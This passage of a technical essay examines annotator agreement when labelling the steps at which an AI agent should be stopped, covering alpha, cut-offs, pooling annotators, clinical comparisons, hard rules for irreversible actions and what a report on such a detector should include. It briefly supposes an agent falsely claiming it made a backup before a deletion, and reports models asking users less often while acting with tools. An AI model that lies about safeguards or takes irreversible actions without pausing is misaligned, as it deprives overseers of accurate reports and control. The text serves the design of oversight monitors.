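| 14% (Anthropic's testers) | 8% | 10% |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 prompts) | Never | 10% |

Asking is the best choice across a wide range of probabilities when the user is attentive, but that range almost disappears when the user is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. After 50 prompts, blocking or continuing is always better. Each needless question can also make the next one less effective, so it does more harm than taking a few seconds to answer. An operator who sends every divided vote to the user could use up the attention the user needs for the most dangerous steps.

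## What low agreement means for a safety-critical target

When annotators agree as rarely as Modgil's three did, a developer can conclude that the target is unfit for training or scoring. If other annotators would have flagged different steps, a detector trained on these flags has learned three people's opinions rather than something about the agent. Alternatively, the developer can conclude that the judgment is contested and that the votes are useful information on how people disagree about it.

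*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives the argument for calling a target with low agreement unfit. The paper is about content analysis, in which people sort material such as news articles into categories. The resulting data are trustworthy only if other people following the same instructions would produce much the same data. Researchers should therefore ask whether the shortfall from perfect agreement is tolerable; showing that agreement beats chance is beside the point. Modgil agrees that one annotator's labels are "an unsuitable optimization target", but recommends training on the spread of annotators' votes.

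The spread of votes is informative only if it differs from step to step, and alpha measures roughly that. If annotators are interchangeable and the label is yes-or-no,

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\pi_i)}{\bar\pi\,(1-\bar\pi)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of a large population that would flag step $i$ and $\bar\pi$ is the average share. Modgil's annotators flagged 17% of actions with an alpha of 0.047, which implies a standard deviation of only about 8 percentage points. Most actions would then draw flags from something like 9% to 25% of people, and a detector that always returned 17% would predict the votes almost as well as a perfect one. In DelegationBench, where alpha was 0.543, the standard deviation comes to about 37 points, so there is much more for a detector to learn.

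A very low alpha counts against the soft label as well as the majority label. It doesn't count against annotator-specific models in the same way, because people with firm but different standards also produce a low alpha. But a developer who calls the disagreement informative needs evidence that either the vote shares or each person's own answers are repeatable.

### The 0.667 and 0.8 cut-offs

Many researchers treat agreement above 0.8 as good and agreement between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 cut-off to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, where he remarked that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below that level. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, brought the convention into language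 research, along with Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on what the labels are for.

ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a software manual that summarises Krippendorff's later advice, recommends rejecting data with agreement below 0.667, usually accepting data with agreement of 0.8 or higher, and using stricter criteria when someone's life is affected. Agreement is below 0.667 for both Modgil's labels and DelegationBench's.

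That result is a reason to check the labels more closely, but it doesn't settle whether they are usable. The cut-offs came from studies that correlated variables, and labeling errors affect a classifier differently. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with artificial data whose true labels they knew. They corrupted the labels of 3,000 items to imitate a human coder's mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 of them, and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels.

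When the mistakes were random, the network didn't learn them, so it scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low kappas. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score against the corrupted labels came out too high. This happened at kappas below about 0.55 when the items' features were very strongly related to their labels, and could happen even above 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

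Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by testing whether two annotators' labels are related on only the items where they disagree. That test doesn't work for a yes-or-no stop label, because on every disputed step one annotator must have said "stop" and the other "continue". A developer can instead apply the test to the type of stop, or list the kinds of step that each annotator flags alone.

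Raters can also miss the cut-offs because some are stricter than others. Even if the shorter lists of flags in Modgil's run had fitted entirely inside the longer ones, alpha would have been 0.63, so three people who ranked every action in the same order of seriousness would have failed the 0.667 test. The lowest possible alpha with lists of those lengths was about −0.20, not −1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) calls universal labels such as "good" and "poor" particularly inappropriate for its own measures because of limits like these.

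### Scores against one annotator

A detector tested against one annotator's labels can't score much better than those labels allow. According to *Consistency is Key* (2023), researchers often treat agreement between people as the upper bound on a model's performance. The true limit is higher, because agreement is also lowered by the second annotator's mistakes, which a good detector can avoid.

The annotators in the earlier Dawid–Skene example each catch 60% of the steps that need a stop and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Stops are needed at 5% of steps, and a perfect detector flags exactly those.

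| Comparison | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator against another | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Perfect detector against one annotator | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Perfect detector against the majority of three | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A developer who saw only the F1 of 0.47 would probably reject a detector that never makes a mistake. If annotators are equally reliable and err independently, a detector's correlation with one annotator can be at most the square root of the correlation between two annotators. If we use alpha as the correlation between annotators, the limit is about 0.74 for DelegationBench and 0.22 for Modgil's run.

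In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge scored 168 images. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, which looks mediocre, but its kappa with the majority of the four was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of the people. These values wouldn't carry over to an ordinary sample, because the kappas were weighted to give partial credit for near misses and the sample was spread evenly over the judge's scores.

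The choice of reference annotator can also change a detector's score considerably. Pochampally found that one model's agreement with the students varied by up to 25.3 percentage points depending on which student served as the reference. The ranking of the ten models was more stable, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.98 across references, though several models could still change rank at a correlation of 0.83.

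Detector rankings are least reliable when the detectors differ in how often they stop the agent. Suppose all annotators and detectors rank 100 steps in the same order of seriousness. A lenient annotator flags the top five and a strict one the top 20, while one detector flags the top six and another the top 18. The first detector has the higher F1 when scored against the lenient annotator (0.91 to 0.43), but the second has the higher F1 when scored against the strict one (0.95 to 0.46).

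Sparse labels make these problems worse. Modgil scored language-model judges against the labels of one annotator, who had flagged eight actions. Two runs of the same judge with the same settings had F1 scores of 0.545 and 0.222, a bigger gap than many papers report between competing methods.

### How many annotators a stable average needs

Averaging several people's labels reduces the part of the disagreement that is specific to each person. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If $\rho$ is the reliability of one annotator's labels, the reliability of an average over $K$ annotators is

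$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

Solving for $K$ gives the number of annotators that a target reliability requires. Alpha stands in for $\rho$ here, which makes the results approximate.

| Reliability of one annotator | Annotators for 0.8 | Annotators for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.047 (Modgil) | 82 | 183 |
| 0.17 (top of the interval for Modgil) | 20 | 44 |
| 0.543 (DelegationBench) | 4 | 8 |

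The interval for Modgil's alpha also includes zero, and at zero no number of annotators is enough, so the estimate of 82 annotators is too uncertain to plan around. But three annotators are far too few with labels like these, because the formula gives their average a reliability of 0.13. In DelegationBench, three students' average reaches 0.78.

Alpha doesn't rise as a team adds annotators, because it measures how interchangeable individual annotators are. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues in its subtitle that the correct measure for pooled labels is the reliability of the pool. The paper is a useful corrective to the habit of reporting single-annotator alpha for a dataset of averaged labels. A team should report both alpha and the reliability of the pool.

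A pool of raters can support a decision even when its members barely agree, as a case described by Kraus and Kroll shows. A technology company was choosing between two classifiers that block controversial questions from reaching a chatbot. On 7,795 questions the classifiers had a kappa of 0.09, and the stricter one flagged 988 that the other let through. Kraus and Kroll had 80 people judge 50 questions that only the stricter classifier had flagged, with about 16 answers per question. Alpha was 0.21, but the formula gives 16-person averages a reliability of about 0.81. Most averages leaned towards "yes, this calls for an opinion or a value judgment", and Kraus and Kroll recommended the stricter classifier.

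The averages were probably stable enough to use, but they didn't quite measure what the company needed to know, which was whether the chatbot should refuse to answer a question. Participants had said whether the question called for a value judgment.

### Why a stable average can still be wrong

The formula assumes that annotators are interchangeable and their errors are independent. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to five language-model judges and treats the result as an upper bound because of these assumptions.

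In Lin's study of automated depression raters, a single combination of model, wording and answer format had a reliability of 0.11. For the average of all 165 combinations (11 models, five wordings and three formats), the formula predicts 0.95 if their errors are independent. Lin measured 0.53, about what nine independent raters would give, because the combinations shared models and wordings and so repeated the same errors. A developer who gets 82 labels by prompting one model 82 ways should also expect much lower reliability than the formula predicts.

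Averaging, like the Dawid–Skene method, also fails to correct errors that all the annotators share. If a thousand people all believe the agent's false claim that it made a backup, they will produce a statistically reliable but incorrect label that allows the deletion to go ahead.

Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* distinguishes replicability, meaning that other coders would produce the same labels, from accuracy, meaning that the labels match a trusted standard. Researchers usually settle for replicability because they rarely have such a standard. A developer does have one for a few kinds of agent step. The developer can check in a test environment whether a backup exists, and can plant dangers whose correct label is known.

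### Intensive-care consultants and their models

Doctors have long had to act on labels that experts dispute. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites kappas of 0.34 among pathologists diagnosing breast lesions, 0.28 among psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.085 among clinicians identifying pneumonia from X-ray reports. Hospitals still have to diagnose pneumonia, so low agreement alone doesn't mean a judgment is unnecessary.

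Their own study measured how such disagreement affects models. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six readings such as heart rate and drug doses. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. The team trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from another database. Within an hour, half of these patients left intensive care alive and the other half died there. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A hospital that trained its model on a different consultant's ratings would therefore have got different results for many cases.

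Pooling the ratings of all 11 consultants didn't help by itself. A model trained on their majority rating had an F1 of 0.254. When Sylolypavan and colleagues pooled ratings only from consultants whose own ratings a model could reproduce well, F1 rose to 0.438. They conclude that developers should check how learnable each expert's labels are before merging them.

The check is worth running, but using it to exclude people is risky. It could exclude a specialist who flags a rare danger, because the model has few examples to learn from, and keep someone who flags every command containing "delete", because that rule is easy to learn. The results are also weak evidence about accuracy. Sixty cases is a small training set, and few of them had an E rating. The consultants had rated how ill a patient was, but the test counted a model as correct only if it gave an A to patients about to leave and an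 E to patients about to die. One consultant's model was correct for 566 of the 2,600.

Two consultants whose ratings were among the easiest for a model to learn still differed sharply. One rated 10% of cases E and 3% C, while the other rated 2% E and 37% C. The kappa between their models was 0.27. Inconsistent ratings would have been hard to learn, so inconsistency is unlikely to explain the gap. Experts can evidently be consistent and still hold different standards, which supports treating some of their disagreement as information.

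The models agreed somewhat more about patients who died (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.267) than about patients who went home or to a ward (0.174). The gap was wider (0.579 against 0.294) with five hours of readings per patient and a looser conversion of ratings into outcomes. Agreement may be higher where the danger is greatest, though the team warns that the scarcity of E ratings limits what can be inferred.

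Lin's results with automated raters suggest that resetting thresholds can reduce disagreement more cheaply than adding experts. Two models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80 against a standard questionnaire. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive, one model would flag 24 and miss 14 of the positives, while the other would flag 80 and miss one. Resetting the raters' thresholds with 40 labelled patients raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement from 40% of patients to 20%. A developer should make this correction before concluding that a judgment is contested. However, disagreement stayed at about one patient in five when Lin used 80 labelled patients.

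### Trivial steps

One agreement coefficient for a whole dataset can't show whether people disagree about things that matter. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes this point about agreement scores in general. Suppose two annotators each flag 60 of 1,000 steps and share 15 of those flags, which gives a kappa of 0.20. If ten of the shared flags cover every dangerous step, the annotators disagree only about trivial steps. If all 15 shared flags are on trivial steps and only one annotator flags each dangerous step, the kappa is still 0.20, but each annotator misses, on average, half of the dangerous steps.

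Low agreement does little harm on trivial steps, such as a third attempt at a failing test. If tests on new annotators support it, a developer can claim that the detector predicts how often people interrupt at such steps, but not that it finds errors. The developer should report the vote shares and the results for each user. If the shares hardly vary, the developer can leave these steps out of training and give users a setting instead, such as a limit on repeated failures. The developer doesn't need a fixed rule that overrides the user, because only a few minutes of the user's time are at stake.

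### Timing within a dangerous stretch

Annotators can also agree that part of a run is going wrong but disagree about when to step in. Modgil believes this happened in the debugging run, and writes that people and detectors both picked out the region from about action 29 to action 50.

The evidence for agreement on the region is thin. The region covers 22 of the 56 actions, so 39% of randomly placed flags would land in it. Modgil's frustration monitor fired on roughly three-quarters of all actions, including nearly everything after action 15, so some of its flags would almost certainly land in the region. All three actions that annotators A and C both flagged are outside it. To show agreement on a region, researchers would have to collect windows like PASTABench's from several annotators and compare their overlap with the overlap expected by chance.

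If annotators agree on the stretch of steps in which the agent should be stopped, the developer can claim that the detector stops the agent before a stated deadline in a given share of runs. That agreement doesn't support a claim that the detector finds the right moment. The report should list early, timely and late stops separately, and should give agreement on the stretch separately from agreement on the exact step.

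When people disagree about where in a stretch of actions to stop an agent, a hard rule is useful at the end of that stretch. The developer can let the learned detector choose when to raise a concern, but require the agent to pause before the first action that nobody can undo. People then no longer have to agree on whether action 33 or action 42 was the right moment to stop it.

### Irreversible actions

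The hardest disagreements are about whether the agent may take an irreversible action at all, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending customer records to another company. Collecting more votes measures the division of opinion more precisely, but it doesn't entitle the majority to decide for the people who bear the loss. On the basis of such votes, a developer can claim at most that the detector enforces a stated policy with a measured error rate, not that it identifies which actions are acceptable.

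A hard rule should replace the learned target when software can check whether an action would break the rule, a single missed stop would do irreparable damage, and the operator is willing to publish the rule and take responsibility for it. "No permanent deletion without a verified backup" meets these criteria, but "No careless edits" doesn't because software can't check for carelessness.

The operator should enforce the rule outside the agent, for example by withholding the permission to delete. Pochampally found that all ten models asked the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A model's correct answer about a rule is therefore weak evidence that an agent built on it will stop in time.

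Hard rules can miss harm done through a series of permitted steps, so the operator still needs a learned detector for cases the rules don't cover. To test it, Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest having an expert panel choose a set of cases and answers in advance, then discarding any classifier that gets too few right. The number of cases limits what a pass can show. A detector that catches all of 60 planted dangers could still miss up to about 5% of such dangers, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 1% takes about 300 planted dangers with no misses.

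### What to report

In a chapter on agreement between annotators, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not merely to accept or reject a labelling scheme. Other people can explore those patterns only if the developer publishes enough of the labels. A useful report on a detector that stops agents would include the following.

- **Every vote**, with an anonymous code for each annotator, the type of stop and any reason given. Majority labels and soft labels can be rebuilt from the votes, but not the other way round.
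- **The instructions and the procedure**, including discarded passes and how the team chose its annotators. Krippendorff warns that letting coders discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus inflates agreement, so the report should say if either happened.
- **Agreement with an interval.** Hayes and Krippendorff resample the data many times and also estimate the probability that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum. In their example, five people rated news articles with an alpha of 0.76. The probability that the true value was below 0.8 was 95%, and for 0.7 it was 1%. Their method requires independent items, which neighbouring steps are not, so a developer should resample whole runs. With a single run, that is impossible.
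- **Agreement by consequence**, with separate figures for trivial steps, dangerous stretches and irreversible actions, and the number of flags behind each.
- **Each annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers.** *Consistency is Key* notes that language researchers rarely, if ever, report this.
- **The detector's results against each annotator**, next to the results of other annotators on the same steps. Kraus and Kroll advise using F1 and accuracy only where a team has reason to merge the labels, and comparing distributions where it wants to preserve the disagreement.
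- **Missed stops on planted dangers**, with the number of dangers planted.
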